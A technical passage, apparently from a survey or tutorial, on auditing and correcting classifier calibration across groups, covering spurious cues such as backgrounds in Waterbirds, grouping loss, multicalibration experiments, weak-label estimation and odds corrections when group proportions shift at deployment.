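If the held-out data lacks cases where the cue misleads, an auditor can create them. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) cut the birds out of held-out Waterbirds images and placed them on new backgrounds. Five networks trained the standard way correctly classified 92.0% of the original images of waterbirds on water. They got 93.2% right when the new background was also water, so the editing itself didn't cause the drop to 40.6% when it was land. Mansouri doesn't report confidence for the edited images, but with two classes, confidence in the predicted class can't fall below 50%, so the networks must have been at least 9 points overconfident on the birds moved to land.

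Editing images works only for a cue that an auditor already suspects and can replace without changing the label. The edited images show how the classifier behaves when the cue fails, but not how often the cue fails, so an auditor who mixes them into a calibration set has to choose how much weight to give them.

### The set of the classifier's own mistakes

A richer group class can reveal more errors, but if it includes every possible group, only a classifier that makes no mistakes can pass the audit. One of those groups is the set of images the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's accuracy there is zero, and with two classes its confidence is at least 50%, so it is at least 50 points overconfident. Kim and colleagues make the same point about multiaccuracy, where satisfying every possible test would require learning every label exactly, which isn't possible from a small sample.

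They also prove a more gradual version. Suppose a group makes up a share γ of all cases, and the class contains a function that equals the true label, coded as +1 or −1, inside the group and 0 outside it, up to an average difference of τ. The error rate in the group of any classifier that is multiaccurate with error α is then at most

2(α + τ) / γ

For a 5% group with α = 0.001 and τ = 0, the limit is 4%. As the class comes closer to containing the labels themselves, multiaccuracy comes closer to requiring correct predictions.

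An auditor who sees only the two cues can't isolate the mistakes of the best predictor based on them. The cues define four kinds of image and therefore 16 possible groups, counting the empty one. The predictor is calibrated on all of them, and none contains exactly its mistakes, because it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on each kind of image. If the auditor sees the pixels, which differ between photographs, a flexible enough function could pick out every mistake in a held-out sample. But that function would have memorised those photographs and would be useless for new ones.

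Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider an auditor who, after the outcomes are known, points to a group that did better than predicted. Either the learning algorithm overlooked something or the group was lucky. The researchers therefore hold the predictor responsible only for groups that a limited computation can identify from the data available beforehand, such as groups defined by combinations of four attributes or by small decision trees.

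Even a limited class of groups can show large calibration gaps by chance. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, with 80% confidence on every image, and each group has 50 images. Among 20 independent groups, the largest apparent overconfidence would average about 11 points. Among 1.5 million, the number of groups that can be defined by combining four of CelebA's attributes, it would average about 30 points, more than the real error of the background-only classifier. Overlap between the groups reduces this effect.

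The sample size Kim and colleagues give for one round of auditing a finite list of groups grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Up to unknown constants, auditing 1.5 million groups takes about three times as many images as auditing 20, for the same tolerance and a 5% chance of failure. For other classes of groups, a measure of the class's complexity replaces the logarithm. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon find the same trade-off for boosting, where a more expressive class gives stronger guarantees but is harder to learn. A large neural network that can memorise the whole calibration set is too complex for such a bound to help.

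Testing the groups on images that weren't used to form them protects against memorised mistakes. Modenesi and colleagues use 30% of the data to form the groups and another 30% to measure their errors, leaving 40% for fitting the classifier if necessary. A group that exists only because of noise in the first part will usually have no gap in the second.

### Grouping loss

An auditor needs some variation to find, which means inputs with the same score but different true probabilities. Grouping loss measures this variation. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, start from an established result that splits the expected squared error of a classifier's probabilities into three parts:

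squared error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss is the average squared difference between each score and the observed frequency at that score. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score, averaged over scores. The irreducible loss remains even if every score equals the true probability.

For the background-only classifier, the calibration loss is zero. The true probability of being correct is 99.4% for the 86% of images whose cues agree and 67.9% for the 14% whose cues conflict, so the grouping loss is

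0.86 × (0.994 − 0.95)² + 0.14 × (0.679 − 0.95)² = 0.012

The classifier's squared error is 0.0475, and the best predictor using both cues would still have an error of 0.0355. Recalibrating the scores does not remove the grouping loss, because images with the same score still share a score afterward.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, but an auditor can still calculate a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs at each score level into regions and compare the observed frequencies across them. The variance between regions is a lower bound because variance within regions can only add to the grouping loss. The bound depends on how the inputs are divided. Splitting the two-cue images by whether the cues conflict gives the full 0.012, while splitting them by background gives zero. With a shape feature that is right only 70% of the time, the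 bound is 0.0017, about a seventh of the true value.

Their method works as follows.

1. Sort the cases into about 15 bins by score.
2. Split the data in half. On one half, fit a decision tree to the outcomes in each bin, using the output of the network's second-to-last layer as its inputs. The leaves of the tree are the regions.
3. On the other half, calculate the observed frequency in each region and the variance between the regions of a bin.
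4. Subtract the part of the variance that comes from having few cases per region.
5. Subtract the part that comes from putting different scores in the same bin.

Of 15 image networks trained on ImageNet, most had a substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys or tattoos. After recalibration, ConvNeXt was well calibrated there on average, but it was still strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. The networks showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images. Similarly, a language model that sorts questions by topic had a substantial grouping loss on topics it hadn't been trained on, but little or none on those it had.

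The two-cue example suggests one reason for such a difference. If the background's reliability rises from 95% to 99%, the grouping loss falls from 0.012 to 0.0007, because the shape adds less information. A low grouping loss on data like the training data therefore does not guarantee a low loss on other data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also warn that their bound may be loose, since a tree may divide the data into poor regions. A high bound is good evidence of a problem, but a bound near zero may only mean that the tree or its inputs missed the relevant feature.

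### Choosing the class and reading an audit that finds nothing

1. Name the feature a person would rely on, such as the bird's shape, and check that the auditor's inputs contain it. One way is to train a simple model to predict the label from those inputs on images where the background is right half the time. If its accuracy on new images of this kind is near 50%, the auditor can't recognise the bird.
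2. Count the held-out images in which the suspected cue is wrong. If there are only a few, collect images from elsewhere or edit the cue.
3. Let the auditor split on the classifier's score as well as on its inputs, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.
4. Begin with a short list of groups or shallow trees. Enlarge the class only while the gaps it finds also appear on images that played no part in the search.
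5. Repeat the search with simulated outcomes drawn from the classifier's own scores. The largest gaps in these runs show what chance can produce.
6. Look at the images with the largest predicted errors. When Kim and colleagues did this for the face classifier, the top images in the first round were all women and the bottom ones all men in suits, which suggests that the classifier used suits as a cue.

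An auditor who finds nothing can test the audit by planting an error and running it again. For example, the auditor could raise the classifier's confidence by 10 points on images like those under suspicion, using only images whose confidence is low enough to allow the increase. An audit that misses the planted error couldn't have found a real one of the same size.

An audit should also report which errors it has ruled out. Modenesi and colleagues give an interval for the average error in every pocket they test and list the pockets with too few cases to test. If a pocket's interval lies between −5 and +5 points, an average error of more than 5 points is unlikely there. In the care-management data, the audit flagged no pockets for a model trained to predict illness, and the intervals for the forest's pockets ruled out average errors above 0.25 conditions.

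The rule for which pockets to test can exclude those where a spurious cue misleads the model. A pocket needs at least 100 cases, and the model's predictions must imply at least 10 cases with the outcome and 10 without. Using predictions prevents the auditor from choosing pockets according to their results. But the background-only classifier gives waterbird-shaped birds on land a 5% score, so the rule requires 200 of them. The audit would list a pocket of 100 as untested, even though the classifier predicts 5 waterbirds and there would be about 32.

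## What multicalibration adds in experiments

Multicalibration requires held-out labels, computing time and a list of groups, so it is worth running only if it corrects errors that remain after standard training and ordinary recalibration. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times to test this. They found little benefit for neural networks on tabular data and often a clear benefit for large image and text models.

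### The comparison

Hansen and colleagues compared standard training alone with standard training followed by one of several corrections. Three of these ignore groups: Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which replaces each score using a non-decreasing step function. The others were the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a family of algorithms from *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023). The family treats the task as a repeated game in which one player looks for miscalibrated groups and the other adjusts the predictions.

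They defined the groups from recorded features, such as age or the words in a review, and required each group to contain at least 0.5% of the data. The last column of the table assumes that each group makes up the same share of the 20% test set as of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Groups | Smallest group in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | income above $50,000 | 195,665 | 9 | 259 |
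| Bank Marketing | client subscribes to a deposit | 45,211 | 15 | 297 |
| Credit Default | borrower defaults | 30,000 | 13 | 45 |
| HMDA | lender accepts a mortgage application | 114,185 | 12 | 204 |
| MEPS | household makes 10 or more medical visits | 11,079 | 14 | 141 |
| CelebA | blond hair | 202,599 | 18 | 1,740 |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in a tissue image | 455,954 | 17 | 762 |
| CivilComments | toxic comment | 447,998 | 13 | 1,690 |
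| Amazon Polarity | positive review | 399,980 | 15 | 452 |

The main measure was the largest smooth ECE in any group, computed on the probability of one class. For each method, Hansen and colleagues kept the settings that gave the lowest value on validation data. They averaged the results over five random splits of the training and validation data for the tabular datasets and three for the others, keeping the test set fixed.

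### Tabular data

The table shows the worst-group smooth ECE, in percentage points, for small neural networks.

| Dataset | Standard training | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithms | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Bank Marketing | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Credit Default | 6.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
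| HMDA | 9.2 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| MEPS | 8.6 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

Most of these differences are within the variation between splits. The exception is HMDA, where isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement without using group information.

The test sets are also too small to reveal modest gains. In Credit Default, the smallest group is married borrowers over 60, with about 45 people in the test set. Even if a classifier predicted the group's true default rate of 27% for each of them, the measured rate would differ from 27% by about 5 points on average. Averaging over five splits doesn't remove this noise because the test set never changes.

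The original algorithm's results look better than they are, because it lost much of the networks' accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, original algorithm | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 81.2% | 61.5% | 58.9% |
| Bank Marketing | 90.1% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| Credit Default | 81.9% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| HMDA | 82.4% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
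| MEPS | 86.4% | 83.5% | 83.1% |

The selection rule probably explains this. Hansen and colleagues chose settings by worst-group calibration error alone, and one option was to use all the training data for post-processing. Then the starting predictor gives everyone a score of 50%, and the algorithm has only group membership to work with. On Bank Marketing, Credit Default and MEPS, the original algorithm's results are identical to three decimals for six kinds of base model, as one would expect if the base model were not used. Anyone running such a search should also set a minimum accuracy or choose settings by log loss.

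Multicalibration usually reduced the worst-group error by at least 5 points for support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes, a simple model that treats features as independent. Some of this improvement arose because Hansen and colleagues used the support vector machine's predicted labels as probabilities, so its confidence was always 100%. Isotonic regression often did nearly as well. For naive Bayes on MEPS, it lowered the error from 28.7 to 12.2 points, and the original multicalibration algorithm lowered it to 10.4.

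Hansen and colleagues repeated the tabular experiments with a second list of groups and reached much the same conclusions, except for logistic regression.

| Dataset, second list of groups | Correction | Overall ECE (points) | Worst-group smooth ECE (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | none | 1.2 | 11.6 | 77.9% |
| ACS Income | isotonic | 0.5 | 10.5 | 77.5% |
| ACS Income | original algorithm | 0.6 | 3.8 | 78.0% |
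| HMDA | none | 1.6 | 16.8 | 82.7% |
| HMDA | isotonic | 0.2 | 11.5 | 75.4% |
| HMDA | original algorithm | 0.7 | 2.6 | 86.2% |

The overall ECE was low, but one group had a large error that a single correction curve couldn't fix. The groups included people under 21, people working very few hours and applications handled by a particular agency. Logistic regression adds up the effects of its features, so it probably couldn't represent how these characteristics interact with other features. The original algorithm can adjust each group separately, and on HMDA this also raised accuracy.

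### Image and text models

Hansen and colleagues trained larger networks on image and text data. ViT and DistilBERT are transformers that start from pretrained weights, while the other three are convolutional networks trained from scratch. The table again shows worst-group smooth ECE in points.

| Dataset and network | Standard training | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithms | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
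|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT | 6.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Camelyon17, ViT | 7.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Camelyon17, DenseNet-121 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| CivilComments, DistilBERT | 6.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Amazon Polarity, ResNet-56 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

The original algorithm cut the error by at least half in four of the six cases. Accuracy changed by about one point or less in most cases, but it fell from 86.7% to 84.8% on Amazon Polarity. On CelebA, ResNet-50 was already well calibrated in every group, and the corrections that ignore groups made its calibration worse.

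Multicalibration was unnecessary for DistilBERT on CivilComments. Isotonic regression had the lowest worst-group error, 3.2 points, and also cut overall ECE from 2.1 points to 0.2. A plausible reason is that the network's errors went in the same direction in most groups, so one curve could correct them all.

Large samples probably help explain why multicalibration did better here. The smallest groups have hundreds or thousands of test images, which makes real differences easier to measure, and the algorithm has more data for estimating its corrections.

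### The cost in data and time

Setting cases aside for post-processing leaves fewer to train the base model, unless they are reused. For neural networks on HMDA, worst-group calibration error was lowest when 40% of the training data was set aside, but accuracy was about 2 points lower than at 10%, where it was highest.

Hansen and colleagues also ran the algorithms on the model's training data. This occasionally helped, but usually it made no difference or did harm. On Credit Default, it raised the worst-group error of many models by 5 to 10 points. A network that fits its training data closely has few calibration errors on that data, so the algorithm has little to correct.

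The algorithms are also sensitive to their settings. Across 30 combinations of tabular dataset and model, at least 15 different configurations of the game-based algorithms performed best. A full search takes one to two hours with 100,000 held-out cases, often for a gain of only 2 or 3 points. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression or another ordinary method first and checking whether the result for the worst group is good enough.

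### Why standard training may be enough

A classifier that is close to the true probabilities must be nearly calibrated on every large group. Hansen and colleagues attribute an early version of this result to Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*. Suppose the classifier's squared error exceeds that of the true probabilities by D. This excess is the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities. If a group makes up a share w of the population, its average squared distance is at most D/w, so

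gap in the group ≤ √(D / w)

For the background-only classifier, D is 0.012 and the conflicting images make up 14% of the total, so the bound is 29 points, close to the actual gap of 27. To guarantee a gap below 10 points in a group that makes up 5% of the images, D would have to be below 0.0005, which nobody can check on real photographs.

In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a bound on multicalibration error that doesn't require the network's predictions to be close to the true probabilities. The bound covers every group that a small network with k nodes can compute from the input and the score. If a network with n nodes has squared loss within ε of the lowest that any network of that size can reach, its multicalibration error is at most √(α + ε), for all but (k + 2)/α values of n.

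The proof uses the same kind of update as the original algorithm.

1. Suppose a small network finds a group on which the large network's error exceeds √(α + ε).
2. Adding a multiple of the small network's output to the score lowers the squared loss by more than α + ε.
3. The combined predictor is itself a neural network, with about n + k nodes.
4. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size. It can therefore fall by more than α between n and n + k nodes for only a limited number of sizes.
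5. For every other size, a network with n nodes could have achieved most of the same improvement, so the original network was not within ε of the best.

The same argument works for the log loss. Błasiok and colleagues also show that a small penalty on network size avoids the exceptional sizes.

In the two-cue example, the background-only classifier's violation on the conflicting images is 0.14 × 0.271 = 0.038. To rule out this classifier, α + ε must be below 0.038², or 0.00144. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.0004 and groups that a 10-node network can compute, the theorem's guarantee holds for all but at most 12,000 network sizes.

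The condition on the loss is harder to meet, because the theorem concerns the loss on the whole population, while training minimises the loss on a finite sample, which large networks can fit almost perfectly. Błasiok and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent finds a good enough network, or say how many examples it would need. They warn against concluding that training alone ensures fairness.

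A reliable spurious cue makes the condition even harder to meet. If the background matches the label 99% of the time, training can come within 0.0007 of the best possible loss and still leave the classifier 7 points overconfident when the cues conflict.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for model classes that are too simple. Błasiok and colleagues note that the best sigmoid of a linear function may not be calibrated overall, which is consistent with the poor group results for logistic regression. The theory doesn't explain why small networks on tabular data needed less correction than large ones on images and text. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the large networks did not represent the relevant groups well enough. Overfitting is another possibility, since a model that memorises its training data no longer has close to the lowest population loss.

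### Did the groups include cases where a cue misleads?

These experiments define groups mostly by demographic attributes and other recorded features. Several spurious cues are used to define groups, but no group consists of the cases where those cues conflict with better evidence.

In CelebA, Hansen and colleagues' groups include men and women. A predictor that gave every man a 2% chance of being blond and every woman a 24% chance, matching the share of each sex that is blond, would be calibrated on both groups but would never label anyone blond. The other groups, such as people with bangs or glasses, don't single out men whose hair looks blond. The measured error for "men" is therefore a poor guide to how the network treats blond men.

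CivilComments has a similar limitation. About 36% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A classifier that gave every such comment a 36% probability of being toxic would be calibrated on the group but would treat insults and harmless remarks alike. A more useful group would be comments that mention an identity but contain no hostile language according to a separate model.

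In Camelyon17, part of the large improvement may come from using slides as groups. The share of tumour images is 50% at each hospital but varies from 0.2% to 92.7% between slides. Hansen and colleagues shuffled the original training and test sets together, so images from one slide can appear in both new sets. An algorithm given the slide can therefore learn its tumour rate in training and use it in testing, but this wouldn't help with a slide from a new patient.

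These results show that multicalibration can correct group errors that a single curve leaves uncorrected. They don't measure how much it would help on ducks in forests, because none of the groups matches that case.

### Later comparisons

Jin and colleagues found large errors in the worst group when they tested linear models on tabular data, a convolutional network on images and DistilBERT on text, so they disagree with the view that standard training is often enough. The table shows worst-group smooth ECE in points on their three classification tasks. MCBoost corrects the worst combination of group and score level in each round, while LSBoost fits a small model at every level. For both, the table gives the best result among six choices for the number of levels.

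| Task | No correction | Multiaccuracy | MCBoost | LSBoost | Jin and colleagues' trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 29.1 | 16.9 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| Income | 28.2 | 9.4 | 18.2 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Toxic comments | 11.9 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Their tree method did best on all three tasks, although on income it was hardly better than multiaccuracy fitted with one linear model. The comparison doesn't include Platt scaling or isotonic regression, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required knowing the groups. The starting models were also weak. The skin-lesion network had a squared error of 0.226, while always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

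*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) studied much smaller groups. It covered 80 tasks, predicting income and employment in the ten most populous US states over four survey years. It used up to 81 groups at a time, and up to 55 of them each made up less than 0.25% of the population.

The researchers also tried mixup, which trains on blends of two cases, rather than relying only on post-processing. For example, blending a high earner with a low earner, with a weight of 0.7 on the high earner, creates an artificial person with in-between features and a target of 0.7. Mixup improved on standard training, especially for small groups, and needs no held-out data. Combining it with multicalibration gave an average improvement of up to 14.2% in balanced accuracy and multicalibration violation.

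A more elaborate version, Fair Mixup, did worse than standard training in nearly every experiment. Halevy and colleagues traced this to its group-balanced training batches and its fairness penalty. Their violation measure is the largest gap in any group and score interval, so a few people can determine it when the groups are this small.

Language models raise the same problem of overfitting. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) used multicalibration to improve the models' confidence scores. According to Hansen and colleagues, the paper modified the standard algorithm to choose its score levels adaptively, and to stop when a set becomes too small or when the squared error on held-out data no longer falls. Stopping based on held-out error would also guard against the loss of accuracy in the tabular experiments, and MCGrad has a similar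 safeguard. The paper did not focus on protected groups, so its results are evidence about better confidence scores overall.

### When clean labels are scarce

All of these methods need a calibration set with correct labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) shows how to estimate the errors from weaker information. In one setting, the auditor has a sample of confirmed positive cases and a larger unlabelled sample. The violation for a group and score level is then

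π · (share of positives in the set) − (average over unlabelled cases of score × membership in the set)

where π is the share of positives in the population.

This works exactly in the two-cue example. The background-only classifier gives a score of 5% to images on land whose shape indicates a waterbird. These images make up 4.5% of waterbirds and 7% of all images. With π = 0.5, the estimated violation is 0.5 × 0.045 − 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.019, the same as full labels would give.

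The result depends on knowing π. If the auditor believes that 45% of the birds are waterbirds, the estimated gap on these images falls from 27 to 24 points, which is still useful. But for images on water with a waterbird shape, the scores appear 5.5 points too high instead of 4.4 points too low, so a correction would move them the wrong way. The positive sample must also be representative. If the waterbird photographs come from a guidebook that shows them only on water, the estimate leaves out waterbirds on land.

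A second setting needs no labelled cases, only two unlabelled samples with different, known proportions of positives. The method divides by the difference between those proportions, so sampling errors grow as the proportions get closer. If 60% of one sample and 40% of the other are positive, dividing by 0.2 multiplies sampling errors roughly fivefold.

The experiments in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* indicate that estimates from weak labels can track those from clean labels, that models trained on weak labels are often less well calibrated, and that weak labels can improve even a model trained on clean ones. The approach is therefore worth considering when correct labels are expensive and the class proportions are well known.

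### Which option did best

| Condition | What did best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on tabular data, demographic groups | Standard training, with isotonic regression as a cheap check | Hansen and colleagues: most differences within the variation between splits |
| Linear or logistic model whose groups depend on combinations of features | Multicalibration | Hansen and colleagues: worst-group error from 11.6 to 3.8 points on income |
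| Linear model, and little time for tuning | Multiaccuracy | Jin and colleagues: 9.4 points on income, against 8.7 for the best method |
| Large image model, more than 200,000 examples | The original multicalibration algorithm | Hansen and colleagues: lowest error in all four cases, though one gain was very small |
| Errors that go the same way in most groups | Isotonic regression | Hansen and colleagues: 3.2 points on CivilComments, against 4.3 for multicalibration |
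| Many groups below 0.25% of the data | Mixup in training, then multicalibration | Halevy and colleagues: 80 tabular tasks |
| Few clean labels but known class proportions | Corrections from weak labels | *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* |
| Known spurious cue, with a recognisable conflict group | Untested in these experiments | The conflict group would have to be in the group class |

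## When group proportions change at deployment

A classifier calibrated on every recognisable group in training can become badly overconfident when the proportions of the groups change. Suppose birdwatchers in a new region photograph ducks in woodland as often as on ponds. The background then no longer helps identify the bird, but the classifier still treats it as a strong cue. Its predictions are easy to correct if one can see the background of each image and knows how common each kind of bird now is against it. Otherwise, one has to estimate the new proportions from unlabelled images or use a classifier that doesn't depend on the background.

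### New weights for the signed gaps

Because the overall gap is the size-weighted average of the groups' signed gaps, new weights give the gap after a shift. For the background-only classifier, the gaps of −5 points where the background is right and +95 points where it misleads cancel in training. If the background becomes uninformative, it is right half the time, and

0.50 × (−5) + 0.50 × 95 = 45

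The classifier is now right 50% of the time and still reports 95% confidence.

This calculation assumes that the shift changes how many images belong to each combination of label and background, but not what the images within a combination look like. Waterbirds on land therefore get the same scores, and their gap stays the same. Groups that depend on the label are the right ones for this forecast, even though they are no use for recalibration.

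The forecast fails if the groups are defined by the cues alone. In training, the best predictor from both cues always predicts the label the background indicates. It is calibrated both where the cues agree (99.4% confidence) and where they conflict (67.9%), so the forecast is an overall gap of zero whatever the new weights. But among 1,000 images from the new region, the cues conflict in 500, and the shape is right in 450 of those and the background in only 50. The predictor is therefore right 10% of the time where the cues conflict, which makes it 58 points overconfident. Where they agree, it is right 90% of the time and 9 points overconfident. Overall, its average confidence is 83.6% and its accuracy is 50%.

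The table shows how quickly the problem grows. The shape is right 90% of the time throughout.

| Background is right | Gap, background-only classifier (points) | Gap, predictor from both cues (points) | Background's label is right, cues agree | Background's label is right, cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (training) | 0 | 0 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 5 | 3.7 | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 15 | 11.2 | 97.3% | 30.8% |
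| 50% | 45 | 33.6 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 90 | 67.3 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

A fall from 95% to 90% barely changes the overall calibration gap of the predictor that uses both cues, but it makes the predictor 18 points overconfident on the conflicting images.

### Covariate shift and changed label probabilities

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the true probability of each label for a given input stays fixed. Suppose an editor selects photographs with conflicting cues until they make up half the collection. The editor never looks at the true label, so the label suggested by the background is still right in 67.9% of the conflicting images. The predictor that uses both cues stays calibrated, with 83.6% confidence and 83.6% accuracy. The background-only classifier becomes 11 points overconfident, which is the average of its calibration gaps on agreeing and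 conflicting images, reweighted for the new proportions.

In the new region, the true probabilities change for the same input. A duck-shaped bird on land had a 32% chance of being a waterbird in training and has a 90% chance now, because waterbirds on land have become ten times as common and landbirds on land about half as common.

Whether a change in group proportions counts as covariate shift depends on how much the image reveals about the label. If the image determines the label, the true probability is always 0 or 100%, and changing the mixture can't alter it. If the shape is right 99.9% of the time, the correct confidence in the shape's label when the spurious feature disagrees rises only from 98.1% to 99.9%. If the shape is right 99% of the time, that confidence rises from 84% to 99%. The problem is therefore most serious in tasks where the evidence is weak, such as many medical ones.

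### Correcting the odds

If one knows the background and the new proportions, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let a be the background, π_a the share of waterbirds among training images with that background, and π′_a the share at deployment. In training, the odds that image x shows a waterbird are

odds(x) = [P(x | waterbird, a) / P(x | landbird, a)] · [π_a / (1 − π_a)]

The assumption that images within a combination of label and background look the same means that the first factor doesn't change. Only the second does, so

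new odds(x) = odds(x) · [π′_a / (1 − π′_a)] / [π_a / (1 − π_a)]

In the example, the share of waterbirds among birds on land rises from 5% to 50%, so the odds that a bird on land is a waterbird rise by a factor of 19. On water, the odds fall by the same factor. The predictor that uses both cues gives a duck-shaped bird on land a 32.1% probability of being a waterbird, which is odds of 0.474. Multiplying these odds by 19 gives 9, or a probability of 90%, which leaves 10% for landbird, the label the background suggests. The background-only classifier gives every bird on land a 5% probability of being a waterbird, or odds of 1/19, so the correction raises it to exactly 50%.

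| Predictor, background right 50% of the time | Correction | Average confidence | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | none | 95% | 50% | 1.52 |
| Background only | odds | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Both cues | none | 83.6% | 50% | 0.79 |
| Both cues | odds | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |

The corrected background-only classifier is calibrated but uninformative, because it does not use the shape. The uncorrected predictor that uses both cues has a higher log loss than always predicting 50%, although it contains all the information needed to be 90% accurate.

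The correction for CelebA portraits after group-balanced training, with separate intercepts for men and women, used the same formula. The correction is also necessary for Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues gave the validation and test sets different group proportions from the training set. On water, waterbirds outnumber landbirds 5.7 to 1 in training, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds 3.5 to 1 in validation. A "waterbird" score of 95% on water that is calibrated for the training mixture should therefore become 49% for the validation mixture. ECE on the Waterbirds test set combines the effect of this change in proportions with any calibration errors the network would make on the training mixture.

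The same adjustment can take place during training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, add the logarithm of each label-and-attribute group's share to the network's logits inside the loss, so the network learns logits suited to groups of equal size. When the attributes have no labels, they estimate the shares from a second network deliberately trained to rely on the cue. They prove that this loss targets the average accuracy over groups, which is the right target if the groups are equally common at deployment. Any other proportions would still require the odds correction after training.

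### Whether the starting scores are calibrated

The correction assumes that the original scores are calibrated within each value of the attribute, and any errors in those scores carry over to the corrected ones. If the classifier gave a duck-shaped bird on land 20% instead of 32.1%, the correction would produce 83% instead of 90%.

Parikh and colleagues measured the difference between two groups' signed gaps after standard training on datasets where the groups have different shares of positive cases. To make the shares differ more, they removed half the positive cases from the group that had fewer, in both the training and test data. The models didn't receive the group as a separate input. The table compares standard training with their strongest attempt to remove group information from the model's internal representation. The third column shows how well a separate model could predict the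 group from that representation after standard training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Positive cases in the two groups | Group recognisable | Difference in gaps, standard training (points) | Difference in gaps, group information removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 6% and 31% | 0.93 | 2 | 23 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 20% and 62% | 0.77 | 22 | 44 |
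| Communities & Crime | 15% and 69% | 0.79 | 23 | 55 |
| Taiwan credit (default) | 12% and 25% | 0.63 | 8 | 11 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 24% and 54% | 0.68 | 13 | 24 |

Standard training calibrated both groups well only where the model could recognise them, including on two chest X-ray tasks, where the measure of recognition was 0.98 and the difference in gaps was 1 point. On the Dutch census, standard training gave predictions that were 12 points too high for women and about 10 points too low for men. After group information was removed, the difference in gaps was close to the difference in the shares of positive cases. On the Dutch census, for example, these differences were 44 and 42 points. This is expected, because a model that can't tell the groups apart gives both the same average score.

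To simulate a shift at deployment, they trained models on data with equal shares of positive cases across groups and tested them on data with increasingly unequal shares. The difference in gaps grew for every method, including standard training. They plot this growth without giving figures, but the odds formula gives the size of the corrections needed. In the Dutch data with equal shares, 33% of both sexes are positive, while in the most unequal version 11% of women and 62% of men are. The correction would have to multiply the odds by 0.25 for women and by 3.3 for men.

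Anyone applying the correction should therefore first recalibrate within each attribute value, on data with the training proportions. The correction will not remove errors that recalibration leaves in a subset, such as the conflicting images. For example, the corrected background-only classifier gives every bird on land a 50% probability of being a waterbird. This is right on average for birds on land, but the true figure is 90% for the duck-shaped ones and 10% for the others.

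### A test on chest X-rays

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) applied this reasoning to pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the paper's training sets, 75% of the X-rays with pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of those without pneumothorax showed none. If the two classes are equally common, a patient with a drain has a 75% chance of pneumothorax, based on the drain alone. On a balanced test set, a network trained on such data gave scores that were too high for patients with drains and too low for patients without.

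They recalibrated each group separately on validation data, weighting the cases so that both groups had the same share of sick patients. This combines per-group recalibration with the odds correction. They then measured the AUROC separately for X-rays in which the drain points to the right answer (aligned) and those in which it points to the wrong one (misaligned). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

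| Network trained the standard way on CheXpert | Recalibration | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | none | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet | per group, equal shares | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | none | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP | per group, equal shares | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | none | 0.898 | 0.642 |
| MedImageInsight | per group, equal shares | 0.730 | 0.893 |

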